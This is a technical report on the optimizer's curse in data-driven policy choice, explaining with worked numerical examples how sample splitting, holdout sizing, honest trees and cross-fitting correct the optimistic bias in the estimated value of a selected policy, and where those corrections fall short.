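# Sample splitting and cross-fitting as remedies for optimism in data-driven decisions, and their limits

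## Why the estimated value of a chosen policy is too high

When someone picks an option because its estimated value is the highest, that estimate tends to be too high. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it arises wherever people use the same data to choose an option and to predict how well it will work. For example, a retailer might test several discounts and roll out the one with the best sales. On average, that discount will do worse after the rollout than it did in the test, even if nobody made a mistake in measuring, because part of its lead came from chance and does not carry over.

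Sample splitting and cross-fitting are two common remedies. In sample splitting, the analyst chooses a policy using one part of the data and estimates its value using another. In cross-fitting, the analyst rotates the parts so that every record is used for both steps, then averages the results. How much either method can correct depends on the source and size of the error.

### Policies, values and estimates

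A policy is a rule that determines which action to take, either for everyone or depending on a person's features. The simplest policy gives everyone the same option, such as one arm of an experiment (one of the treatments to which people are randomly assigned). The value of a policy is the average outcome if it applied to the whole population of interest. Analysts can't observe this value directly, so they estimate it, here with the average outcome among the people who received the policy in the experiment.

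The estimate differs from the policy's value because it depends on which people were drawn. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies over imagined repetitions of the same experiment. If individual outcomes have standard deviation σ and the analyst averages n independent ones, the standard error is σ/√n, so quadrupling the number of people halves it. Bias is the average, over the same repetitions, of the estimate minus the estimand, which is the quantity being estimated. A plain average from a randomly drawn group has no bias for the value of the group's policy, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out over the repetitions.

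Suppose an organisation tests ten policies, each on 400 different people. It measures outcomes as gains over the known average under current practice, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. None of the policies has any effect, so the true value of each is zero. The standard error of each estimate is 1/√400 = 0.05. If the organisation had picked one policy in advance, that policy's estimate would be unbiased and would fall between −0.10 and 0.10 about 95% of the time. Instead, it chooses the policy with the highest of the ten estimates.

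### How picking the highest estimate creates bias

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. In one of its examples, two options have equal true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low, independently of the other. At least one estimate is too high in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the higher estimate is one unit too high three quarters of the time and one unit too low otherwise. On average it is half a unit too high, although each estimate alone is right on average.

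Smith and Winkler's better-known example has three options, each with a true value of zero and an independent, normally distributed estimate with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Someone who takes it at face value will therefore receive 0.85 less than expected on average, which Smith and Winkler call the expected disappointment. This gap scales with the standard error, so for any three equal options with independent normal noise it is 85% of the standard error. It rises to 103% with four options and 154% with ten.

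These figures come from the distribution of a maximum. The highest of n estimates lies below a number x only if all n of them do. If the estimates are independent and each lies below x with probability F(x), then all n do so with probability F(x)ⁿ. The distribution of the highest estimate is therefore shifted upwards from that of a single estimate, and the shift grows with n.

The bias does not depend on normal noise, equal options or even independent estimates. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in two steps. Write v(k) for the true value of policy k and x(k) for its estimate. Let C be the chosen policy, the one with the highest estimate, and B the policy that is truly best. Then

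x(C) − v(C) ≥ x(C) − v(B) ≥ x(B) − v(B).

The left inequality holds because no policy has a higher true value than B, and the right one because no policy has a higher estimate than C. Over repetitions of the experiment, the right-hand term averages zero, because B is the same policy every time and its estimate is unbiased. The left-hand term is the estimate of the chosen policy minus its true value. Its average, which is the optimism of the estimate, is therefore zero or more.

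A reader may still wonder how unbiased estimates can add up to a biased one. The answer is that C, unlike B, changes from one repetition to the next, and it changes with the noise. Write u(k) = x(k) − v(k) for the noise in the estimate of policy k. Optimism is the average of u(C), and one can break it up by policy:

optimism = the sum over all k of Cov( u(k), 1[C = k] ),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together, and 1[C = k] equals 1 when the analyst chooses policy k and 0 otherwise. Under selection by highest estimate each covariance is positive or zero, because a lucky draw for policy k makes its selection more likely. If something unrelated to the noise settles the choice, every covariance is zero and the optimism disappears.

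J. Richard Harrison and James March described the effect in 1984, before it was called the "optimizer's curse". They wrote about "postdecision surprise", the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the analysis predicted. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) lists both terms as names for the winner's curse in managerial decisions. It classes the effect as a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Many sources now say "winner's curse", a term from auctions and competitive bidding, where the firm that bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated its costs. The mathematics is similar, but a data-driven choice need not involve rival bidders, so this report uses "optimizer's curse" from here on. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises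 in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) separates this noise-driven effect from errors that don't come from noise, such as those of a misspecified prediction model.

For the ten policies, the highest estimate averages 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.077, so the organisation would on average report a gain of 0.077 standard deviations from a policy that does nothing. At least one of the ten estimates is positive in 999 of 1,000 such experiments. In about 22 of 100, the highest estimate exceeds 0.098, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5% level, which an analyst would apply if they ignored the other nine policies.

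A policy may be a sensible choice even if its estimated value is too high. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) attributes the problem to a naive estimate of what the decision will bring, not to the decision itself. If the estimates are equally reliable and there is no other information, the policy with the highest estimate is still the one to choose. Smith and Winkler's remedy can take other information into account, because it uses Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of the policy's value.

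### What makes the optimism larger or smaller

Optimism grows with the number of options, but each additional option adds less. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the average distance between the highest and lowest of n normal draws. By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean. The table below converts these figures into optimism for policies with no effect, first with 400 people per policy and then with a total of 4,000 people split equally among the policies.

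| Number of policies | Average highest estimate, in standard errors | Optimism, 400 people per policy | Optimism, 4,000 people in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.112 | 0.251 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.125 | 0.396 |

Going from ten policies to a hundred raises the average highest estimate from 1.54 to 2.51 standard errors, and a thousand policies would raise it only to about 3.2. If the number of participants is fixed, the highest estimate grows much faster, because each added policy leaves fewer people for the others. With a hundred policies and 40 people each, the highest estimate shows an average gain of 0.4 standard deviations even when none of the policies has any effect.

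The optimism is proportional to the standard error, so it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. If the organisation quadruples each group to 1,600 people, the standard error falls to 0.025 and the optimism to about 0.038. With groups of 100, the optimism is 0.154.

Noise shared by all the estimates adds less to the optimism. Smith and Winkler describe competing strategies for one research project, where every estimate rests on the same guess at the probability of technical success. If that guess is too high, all the strategies look better, but their ranking hardly changes. In their two-option example, perfectly correlated estimates are both too high half the time and both too low half the time, so the winner's average error is zero. Negative correlation between the estimates increases the optimism.

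A shared control group works in the same way. Suppose the organisation does not know the average under current practice, estimates it from 400 further people, and subtracts the estimate from each of its ten averages. The standard error of each difference rises from 0.05 to 0.071, but the optimism stays at 0.077 because subtracting the same number from all ten averages does not affect which policy comes first.

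True differences between the options reduce the optimism. When one policy is far better than the rest, it wins almost regardless of noise, and the estimate of a policy that always wins is unbiased. Smith and Winkler examined this with three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a standard error of 1. Their original figures were wrong because of an error in their simulation model. In the new figures, published in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), the disappointment is substantially larger and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart.

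| Gap Δ between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Expected disappointment, in standard errors (corrected) | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the gap is one standard error, the analyst picks the best option nearly three times in four, but the estimate for the chosen option is still too high by more than half a standard error. This optimism becomes small only when the gaps reach two or three standard errors.

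An analyst cannot tell which row applies, because the true gaps are unknown and selection inflates the observed gaps too. Among ten policies with no effect, the best-looking one leads the runner-up by about half a standard error on average. Near-ties also seem to be common. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) calibrated a simulation to experiments from Optimizely, a commercial platform for A/B tests (randomized comparisons of versions of a web page or product). They gave 82% of the arms no effect to match the distribution of effects on that platform, so a choice among ten policies with no effect is an extreme case but a plausible one.

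A policy that depends on people's features is chosen from far more options than the number of treatments suggests. Gelman describes a decision tree in which the analyst picks the better-looking of two actions in each subgroup, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. Selection biases every winning estimate upwards, so averaging them does not remove the bias. Suppose 4,000 people fall into 20 equal subgroups, with 100 people per action in each, and neither action has any effect. If each action's estimate within a subgroup has a standard error of 0.1, the winning estimates, and therefore the estimated value of the policy, are too high by 0.056 on average. Choosing a single action for everybody would reduce this bias to 0.013. The estimate for the tailored policy also looks precise, with a standard deviation of only 0.018 across repetitions, so a typical estimate is three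 standard deviations above the truth.

The 20 binary choices make up about a million possible policies. The bias also arises when an analyst tunes a continuous rule, such as a threshold on a risk score, where the number of possible policies is not finite. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the bias for decisions fitted by optimization. Under this theorem, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. It applies here because the maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them. The paper also connects the bias to overfitting, the gap in machine learning between a model's performance on the data used to fit it and its performance on new data.

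### Optimism, distance from the best policy, and regret

"Too high" leaves open what the estimate is too high against. Berman and colleagues distinguish two targets and connect them with a third quantity, regret. In the notation used above:

- **Error against the chosen policy**, x(C) − v(C). Its average is the optimism. Berman and colleagues call it the selective winner's curse.
- **Error against the best policy**, x(C) − v(B), which they call the global winner's curse.
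- **Regret**, v(B) − v(C), the true value that the decision-maker loses by not having the best available policy.

Subtract the second line from the first. The estimate x(C) drops out, and what remains is v(B) − v(C). Hence

error against the chosen policy − error against the best policy = regret.

The identity holds in every experiment, and so also on average. Suppose one of the ten policies raises outcomes by 0.05 and the other nine do nothing, and suppose that in one experiment a useless policy has the highest estimate, 0.09. That estimate is 0.09 above the true effect of the policy the organisation is about to adopt, but only 0.04 above the true effect of the best policy. The difference of 0.05 is the regret. Since regret is never negative, the error relative to the chosen policy is always at least as large as the error relative to the best policy.

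For two policies with normal noise the averages have closed forms. Let s be the standard error of each estimate, g the true gap between the policies, and a = g/(√2·s). Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability. The worse policy wins with probability Φ(−a), which gives the expected regret that Berman and colleagues report, g·Φ(−a). The optimism is √2·s·φ(a), and the average error against the best policy follows by subtraction. At a tie, where g is zero, the optimism is 0.56 standard errors, the same as in the first row of the table for equal policies. With s = 0.05 the numbers are these:

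| True gap | Probability that the worse policy wins | Optimism | Average error against the best policy | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no worse policy | 0.0282 | 0.0282 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 36% | 0.0265 | 0.0175 | 0.0090 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 0.0220 | 0.0100 | 0.0120 |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.0104 | 0.0025 | 0.0079 |

Both kinds of bias are largest when the policies are tied and shrink as the gap between them widens. Expected regret rises and then falls, peaking at a gap of about one standard error, because a wrong choice loses nothing at a tie and is rare when the gap is wide.

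The error against the best policy also shrinks much faster than the optimism, so confusing the two can make a procedure look safer than it is. Smith and Winkler may have made a mistake of this kind in their original simulation. The figures they withdrew are close to the result of subtracting the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one, though their correction does not explain the error.

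Which quantity matters depends on the decision. Someone who picks the best of several policies, with no default option, needs to know what the chosen policy will deliver, perhaps to judge whether the outcome justifies the cost. For this case, Berman and colleagues use the error measured against the chosen policy's true value. Their example is a large study of many interventions whose winner will shape public policy, where an inflated estimate would promise the public more than the policy will deliver.

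Their other case is the champion-challenger experiment, which tests whether a new policy beats the existing default (the champion) by enough to pay for the change. Here they use the error measured against the best policy's value, because the default is a fixed benchmark and the decision-maker wants a reliable statement that something on trial improves on it. This choice is less clear-cut than the one in their other case. The best policy's value is the right target if the question is whether any challenger is better than the default. But an organisation that adopts the challenger it picked will gain v(C) minus the default's value, and its forecast of that gain includes the full optimism. Suppose that switching in the ten-policy example costs the equivalent of 0.05 per person. The winner's estimated gain exceeds that cost in about 82 of 100 experiments, and switching loses money in all of them.

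Precision also matters more for the challenger. Removing bias usually adds variance, and Berman and colleagues warn that the estimate can become too uncertain to show that the switch is worthwhile, even when it is.

Someone who must adopt one of the policies but does not need to forecast the result is concerned with regret. Regret depends only on which policy is chosen, so subtracting the same correction from every estimate does not change it. With ten useless policies, regret is zero whichever one the organisation adopts, but the organisation's forecast is still 0.077 too high.

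## Splitting the data once

Sample splitting breaks the link between the choice of a policy and the noise in its estimate. It takes five steps:

1. Divide the records at random into two parts, and write down the seed of the random number generator so that others can reproduce the division. In an experiment, divide each policy's group separately so that both parts contain every policy in the same proportions.
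2. Choose a policy using the first part only, by any method.
3. Freeze the policy. Every feature, threshold and tie-breaking rule in it must be settled before anyone looks at outcomes in the second part, the holdout.
4. Estimate the frozen policy's value once, on the holdout. For a single arm of an experiment, this is the average outcome of the held-out people who received it.
5. Report that estimate with an ordinary confidence interval, using a standard error computed from the holdout alone.

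*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) learns a policy on 80% of the households in a survey and evaluates it on the other 20%. To measure uncertainty, it resamples only the held-out households and keeps the policy fixed. It also repeats the exercise over 100 random splits.

### Why the holdout estimate is unbiased

Call the first part A and the holdout H. Let C be the policy chosen on A, v(k) the true value of policy k, and h(k) the estimate of that value from H. The proof needs two conditions:

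- **Independent parts.** The records in A carry no information about the noise in H.
- **An estimator that is unbiased for any fixed policy.** For every policy k that the analyst might have chosen, h(k) averages v(k) over repetitions.

Now hold A fixed and imagine drawing H again and again. C is the same policy in every draw, because it depends only on A. Since the parts are independent, fixing A does not change the distribution of H. The estimator is unbiased for any fixed policy, and C is now a fixed policy, so

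E[ h(C) | A ] = v(C),

where the left side is the average of h(C) over draws of H with A held fixed. This equation holds whatever A contains. It therefore also holds on average over A, and the optimism, which is the average of h(C) − v(C), is zero.

The argument holds however the analyst chose the policy, whether with a neural network, by committee or after trying fifty models, as long as no step used the holdout. The estimate is unbiased for the particular policy chosen, which is a stronger result than errors that average to zero over many analyses. The same reasoning justifies the ordinary confidence interval.

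*Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) defines valid sample splitting by nearly the same pair of conditions. Either condition can fail. A random division gives independent parts if the records are independent, but not if members of one household end up in both parts. A biased estimator also remains biased on new records. If the outcome measure overstates the benefit of one policy, it does so in both parts.

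In the ten-policy example, where no policy has any effect, each half contains 200 people per policy. The standard error of each estimate is 1/√200 = 0.071. The winner's estimate in the first half averages 1.54 × 0.071 = 0.109, but its estimate in the holdout averages zero. The holdout estimate's 95% confidence interval extends 0.139 to either side. The holdout estimate exceeds the usual threshold for a significant gain in 2.5% of experiments, compared with about 22% when the organisation chooses and evaluates on the same data.

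Berman and colleagues tested such intervals in simulated experiments with two equal policies and 20 to 100 total participants. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time when outcomes were normally distributed. With yes-or-no outcomes, they contained it too rarely in the smallest samples, where the normal approximation behind the intervals is poor.

### Early history

Statisticians split samples decades before the optimizer's curse was named. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the practice to a 1931 study in education by Larson, who divided a sample at random to see how much a regression's fit would drop on new records. Horst found a similar drop in 1941 when predicting success in marriage, and its size depended strongly on how the predictor had been built. Stone describes a cautious statistician who sets aside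 a random part of the sample without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left". Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought sounded too confident.

Stone credits Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey with the first clear general statement of a refinement, in 1968. The method, an early form of rotating the parts, sets aside one case, optimizes on the rest, tests on the omitted case and repeats this for every case. They wrote that it "squeezes the data almost dry".

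David Cox analysed the single split in 1975. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates Cox's results, including an efficiency of about 80%, which Vovk considers quite high. Cox also objected that two people who analyse the same data by the same method can get different answers because they divide the data differently, and this objection still applies. Even for one policy fixed in advance, the estimate from a random half of its 400 records has a standard deviation of 0.05 across divisions. Vovk simulated Cox's setting, dividing each data set 100 times, and found that in many cases the division largely determined whether the result was statistically significant.

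Averaging over many random divisions makes the result depend less on any one of them. But Kessler and colleagues warn against treating the repetitions as independent observations, since they all reuse the same records. Treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty. Vovk proposes averaging e-values, a measure of evidence that, unlike ordinary p-values, remains valid when averaged over divisions.

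### What splitting costs the choice

Splitting leaves fewer records for choosing a policy. Suppose two policies differ in true value by 0.1 and each has 400 people, with the standard deviation of outcomes again equal to 1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/400) = 0.071, so the true gap is 1.41 standard errors and the better policy has the higher average 92% of the time. With 200 people per policy, the standard error is 0.1, the gap is one standard error, and the better policy has the higher average 84% of the time. This doubles both the probability of a wrong choice and the expected regret, which rises from about 0.008 to 0.016.

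Both regret and the extra regret from splitting are largest at moderate gaps. Splitting adds only 0.001 at a gap of 0.025 and 0.004 at a gap of 0.2. For very wide gaps, Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimate.

An analyst may want to recover the loss by choosing again on all the data after computing the holdout estimate. This is a legitimate way to pick a policy, but the estimate still applies to the choice made on half the data. If the worse policy in the example has a value of zero, choosing on half the data gives an average value of 0.084, and choosing on all of it gives 0.092. The holdout estimate averages 0.084, so it is slightly too low for the policy chosen on all the data.

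More data can occasionally make the choice of policy worse, so a holdout estimate is not always a safe lower bound for the policy chosen on all the data. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives an example with two options worth 0 and 0.5, where each measurement is one unit too high or too low with equal probability. The chosen option is worth 0.375 on average with one measurement per option and 0.344 with two.

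Shah and Li also prove that no estimator can fully close the gap between the two procedures. They study systems that generate several candidate answers, have a judge score them and return the highest-scoring one. Given K independent scores per candidate, an exactly unbiased estimate exists if the selection rule uses fewer than K scores. If the rule uses K or more, no estimate computed from those scores alone is unbiased for every distribution of scores.

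The simplest case shows why. Take two options with success probabilities p and q, and one yes-or-no record for each. Someone who picks the option with the better record, and tosses a coin if the records are equal, succeeds with probability

½ [ p + q + (p − q)² ].

This expression contains p². The average of a statistic computed from one yes-or-no record per option can contain p, q and pq, but never p², so it cannot match the expression for all values of p and q. With K records per option, the average can contain powers of p only up to K, while the value of the choice requires the power K + 1. Shah and Li show that one new score for the winner is enough to solve this problem.

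An analyst who splits the data once must either adopt the policy chosen on one part, with an unbiased estimate of its value from the other part, or adopt a policy chosen on all the data, with only an approximate estimate of its value.

### How much to hold back

A larger holdout gives a more precise estimate of the chosen policy's value, but it leaves less data for choosing the policy, so the choice is more likely to be wrong. The table shows this for the two policies that differ by 0.1, with 400 people each.

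| Share of data used for choosing | Probability of choosing the better policy | Expected regret | Standard error of the holdout estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 0.026 | 0.056 |
| 50% | 84% | 0.016 | 0.071 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.010 | 0.112 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| 100% | 92% | 0.008 | no holdout |

Raising the share of data used to make the choice from 50% to 80% lowers the expected regret by about 0.006 but raises the standard error of the estimate by more than half. Going from 80% to 90% barely improves the choice and makes the estimate much less precise. Whether going from 50% to 80% is worthwhile depends on what the estimate is for, so no split in the table is best for every purpose.

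Cox's calculations combine the two aims in one measure. In the version that Vovk restates, one of several populations has a positive mean and the rest have a mean of zero. The analyst picks the population with the highest average in the first part and tests it on the holdout. The analyst succeeds if that population is the one with the positive mean and the test result is significant. The table gives Cox's probabilities of success for ten populations when the positive mean is four standard errors of the full sample, which corresponds to one policy with an effect of 0.2 in the ten-policy example. The last row is for a test that uses all the data and adjusts the significance level for the selection.

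| Share of data used for choosing | Success, test at the 10% level | Success, test at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 40% | 79% | 64% |
| 60% | 82% | 53% |
| All the data, adjusted test | 95% | 82% |

Of the three splits, the 10% test does best when 60% of the data is used for choosing, and the stricter test does best at 40%. The holdout should therefore be larger when the test is stricter. *How best to partition data into test and holdout samples?* (2016), a blog discussion, makes the similar point that much depends on how much of the decision is made at the holdout stage.

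A large holdout is right when the organisation will use the estimate to decide whether to adopt any policy, for instance because switching is expensive. It is also right when the choice is easy because there are few candidates or their performance differs widely. John Faraway's *Is data splitting good for you?* adds another reason, the need to convince people who may distrust subtler corrections but accept a result on reserved data. A small holdout is better when the organisation will adopt some policy anyway, the candidates are numerous or complicated, and the estimate is only a rough check.

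Whether a held-out set is too small depends more on its number of records than on its percentage of the data. If outcomes have standard deviation σ, estimating the chosen policy's mean outcome with standard error s requires (σ/s)² held-out people who received that policy. For σ = 1 and s = 0.01, that is 10,000 people, or 1% of a million. With 400 people per policy, holding out 1% would leave only four people to evaluate the chosen policy.

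*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) tested small holdouts for deciding when to stop training a neural network. Out of m records, it held out about √m or m^(2/3), which is 100 or 465 when m is 10,000. At every problem size, both holdouts required less computation than ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves as the holdout in turn, but gave larger errors and more regret.

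For prediction models, *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) concludes that no split size is best in every case. The best holdout is usually larger than a single record and smaller than half the data, and it can be larger when outcomes are noisy or the model is simple. The exact size may not matter much. In *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (2026), policies targeting body-mass index and glucose had broadly similar average held-out value across the splits tried. A workable approach is to decide how precise the estimate must be, hold back enough records for that, and use the rest for choosing. If too few are left to choose well, the data cannot support both tasks with a single split.

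A single split is inefficient in another way when an experiment has many arms, because a plain average uses only the people in the holdout who received the chosen policy. In the ten-policy example, the holdout contains 2,000 of the 4,000 people, but only 200 of them received that policy. If the organisation can instead run the experiment in two stages, it can choose a policy using the first 2,000 people and give it to all of the next 2,000. This reduces the standard error from 0.071 to 0.022.

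### Honest trees

Some learning methods split the data themselves. A causal tree sorts people into groups, called leaves, by their features, and estimates the effect of a treatment in each leaf. In *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Athey and Imbens (2015) call a tree honest if it uses one sample to form the leaves and another to estimate the effects within them, and adaptive if it uses the same data for both.

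Adaptive estimates are too extreme because of the same selection effect as in the optimizer's curse. An algorithm that separates two groups only if their average outcomes differ by more than a threshold is more likely to separate them when noise has widened the difference. An honest tree may still separate the wrong groups, but it estimates their effects without this bias.

Athey and Imbens compared honest and adaptive trees in simulations with three designs. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect 89% to 92% of the time for honest trees and 74% to 89% of the time for adaptive ones. However, honesty reduced accuracy. With 1,000 records, their preferred method had a mean squared error 7% to 24% lower when it used all of them for both steps than when it used 500 for each.

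Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, question honesty as a default in causal forests, which average many such trees. Across 7,500 benchmark data sets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of adaptive ones. Honesty worked reasonably well when effects varied little or the variation was hard to detect. It reduced accuracy when effects varied a lot and there was enough data to detect the variation, because the smaller samples made the trees miss real differences. They measure how accurately a forest predicts individual effects, so their result is not a reason to skip a holdout for the final policy. An analyst can grow an adaptive forest on the first part of the data and still get an unbiased estimate of the policy's value from the second.

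An honest tree does not replace that holdout either. Suppose the policy treats every leaf whose honest estimate is positive. The sample that produced those estimates has then helped to choose the policy, so averaging the same estimates gives an optimistic value, as in the earlier example with 20 subgroups. Valuing such a policy requires a third part of the data.

### Mistakes that undo a split

The most direct mistake is to choose again after seeing the holdout result. If the organisation evaluates all ten policies on the holdout and switches to the best one, its estimate is too high by 0.109 on average. Without splitting, the error would have been 0.077, which is smaller because the full sample is twice the size of the holdout. A subtler version is to evaluate the winner, discard it if the result is negative, and go down the ranking until some policy shows a gain. The reported gain then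 averages 0.056, although no policy has any effect. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course note, warns against the related error of running several experiments and applying a standard significance test to the best one. Anyone with the data can detect a changed choice by repeating the selection on the first part alone and checking whether it yields the reported policy.

Redrawing the split has a similar effect. For one policy fixed in advance, drawing ten random halves and reporting the highest estimate adds 0.077 on average. A reviewer can detect this by rerunning the analysis with a hundred other seeds and checking whether the reported figure lies near the top of the range.

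Preprocessing on all the data is harder to notice because it happens before the split. An analyst might keep only the features that correlate with the outcome across all records, or drop the policies that did badly overall. In the extreme case, the analyst picks the winner on all 4,000 people and then evaluates it on a random half. The estimate is too high by 0.077, the same as with no split, because a policy that was lucky overall was on average equally lucky in both halves. Steps that use only features, such as rescaling ages, usually do little harm, but the proof strictly covers them only if the analyst computes them on the first part and applies them unchanged to the holdout.

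When policies are closely matched, the winner's estimate should be lower on the holdout than on the first part, as in the example, where it fell from 0.109 to zero. If it does not fall on average over many divisions, holdout outcomes may have leaked into the choice, though the drop will also be small if one policy is far better than the others. A more decisive check is to shuffle the outcomes among all the records, so that no policy can have an effect, and rerun the whole analysis from preprocessing to the holdout estimate. Over several hundred shuffles, the estimated gain over the overall average should average close to zero. If it is clearly positive, some step before the evaluation is using the holdout's outcomes.

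## Cross-fitting the choice of policy

Policy-level cross-fitting rotates the split, so that every record helps both to choose a policy and to evaluate one. With K folds, the procedure is:

1. Divide the records at random into K folds of equal size. In an experiment, divide each policy's group separately.
2. Set the first fold aside and learn a policy from the others. Include every step that uses outcomes, such as selecting features or tuning a threshold.
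3. Estimate that policy's value on the first fold.
4. Do the same for every other fold, then average the K estimates.
5. Learn a policy once more, by the same method, on all the records, and deploy it.

Write C(−k) for the policy learned without fold k, and hₖ for an estimate computed on fold k alone. The reported value is

(1/K) × the sum over k of hₖ( C(−k) ).

Each term is an ordinary holdout estimate, so it is unbiased for the policy it evaluates, and the average has no optimistic bias as an estimate of the average value of the K learned policies. Step 2 is essential because if the analyst cross-fits only the auxiliary models (covered in a later section), every record still influences the policy.

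### What the average estimates

The organisation deploys the policy from step 5, which is not one of the K policies that it evaluated. In the earlier example of two policies that differ by 0.1, the policy chosen on all the data is worth 0.092 more than the worse policy on average. The average estimate of this gain is 0.084 with two-fold cross-fitting, because each choice uses half the data, and 0.091 with ten-fold cross-fitting.

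The estimand is therefore the value of the learning procedure at a smaller sample size, averaged over the data sets the procedure might have received. It is usually a little lower than the average value of the deployed policy, although more data can occasionally make a choice worse, as in Shah and Li's example.

An organisation that wants the estimate to apply to the policy it deploys can use a mixture of the K learned policies, giving each person one of them at random. The mixture's value is the average of the K policies' values, so the cross-fitted estimate of it has no optimism. With ten folds, the mixture in the example has a value of 0.091, only 0.001 less than that of the policy learned on all the data.

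The same question about the estimand arises for prediction models. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of models fitted to many data sets of the same size. For ordinary linear regression with normal noise, they prove that, given the features, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error. This is because the true error depends only on the fitted coefficients, the estimate depends only on the residuals, and the two are independent. Cross-validation on someone else's data with the same features would therefore be just as informative about the error of the analyst's own model.

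A choice between two policies is less extreme. In the example, the two-fold estimate averages 0.088 when the organisation deploys the better policy and 0.034 when it deploys the worse one, so it gives some information about whether the choice was right. But the true values are 0.1 and 0, so in the 8% of experiments that lead to the wrong choice, the estimate is too high by 0.034 on average.

Stable choices can also mislead. If the same option wins whichever fold is left out, the cross-fitted estimate equals that option's plain average over all the records, which is the uncorrected estimate. The correction comes entirely from experiments in which the winner changes between folds, so an analyst who trusts the estimate only when the choice is stable brings the optimism back. With the ten policies that have no effect, 400 people each and two folds, the same policy leads in both halves in one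 experiment out of ten, and the cross-fitted estimate then averages 0.109. In the rest it averages −0.012, which brings the overall average to zero.

How much the change of estimand matters in practice depends on how quickly the procedure improves with more data. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested policies that treat the fixed share of people with the highest predicted benefit. In eight settings with known effects, policy-level cross-fitting reduced the average absolute bias by 58% to 92%, measured against the true value of the policies learned on the same folds. In two of the settings, Li also compared the estimates with the value of the policy learned on all the data. The average errors were +0.017 and −0.019 for the cross-fitted estimates, and +0.181 and +0.237 for estimates that reused the data. Training on the smaller sample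 therefore made little difference in these two settings. Seven of the eight settings use the features of the same group of people, so they provide little evidence about how the result varies between populations.

Someone who deploys the policy from one particular split may prefer an estimate for that policy alone. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, propose one for prediction models. Let e be the holdout estimate for the model in question, with sampling variance σ², and let ē be the average estimate over many other random splits. Let τ² be the variance in true performance between models learned on different splits. The simpler of their two estimators is

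( e/σ² + ē/τ² ) / ( 1/σ² + 1/τ² ).

If the models hardly differ in true performance, τ² is small and most of the weight goes to the average over splits. If they differ a lot, most of it goes to the holdout estimate. Pan and colleagues tried this on bicycle-rental data, training on 80 records and testing on 220. For a quantity of about 17,700, the combined estimate had an average absolute error of 1,940, compared with 2,050 for the holdout alone and 2,040 for the cross-validation average, which is a modest improvement. The method also assumes that true performance is normally distributed across splits. This assumption is a poor fit for a choice between a few policies, because true performance can then take only a few values.

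### Estimating the value of the best policy

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, often requires estimating the value of the best available action. Using the highest estimate overstates this value. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed the double estimator, which *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes. It applies sample splitting to actions instead of policies, choosing an action on one part of the data and estimating its value on the other. Swapping the two parts and averaging the two estimates gives two-fold cross-fitting, which has a lower variance.

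The double estimator removes the optimism, but it errs low for the value of the best action. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) derives this from the estimator's average, which in the notation used here is

the sum over all k of P(C = k) × v(k),

where P(C = k) is the probability of choosing action k. The probabilities add up to one, so the sum cannot exceed the highest true value. It falls below that value whenever the procedure sometimes picks an inferior action.

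By the identity in the first section, an estimate's error against the best policy equals its error against the chosen policy minus regret. The double estimator's average error against the chosen policy is zero, so on average it falls short of the best policy's value by the expected regret of a choice made on half the data. In the two-policy example, this shortfall is 0.1 − 0.084 = 0.016.

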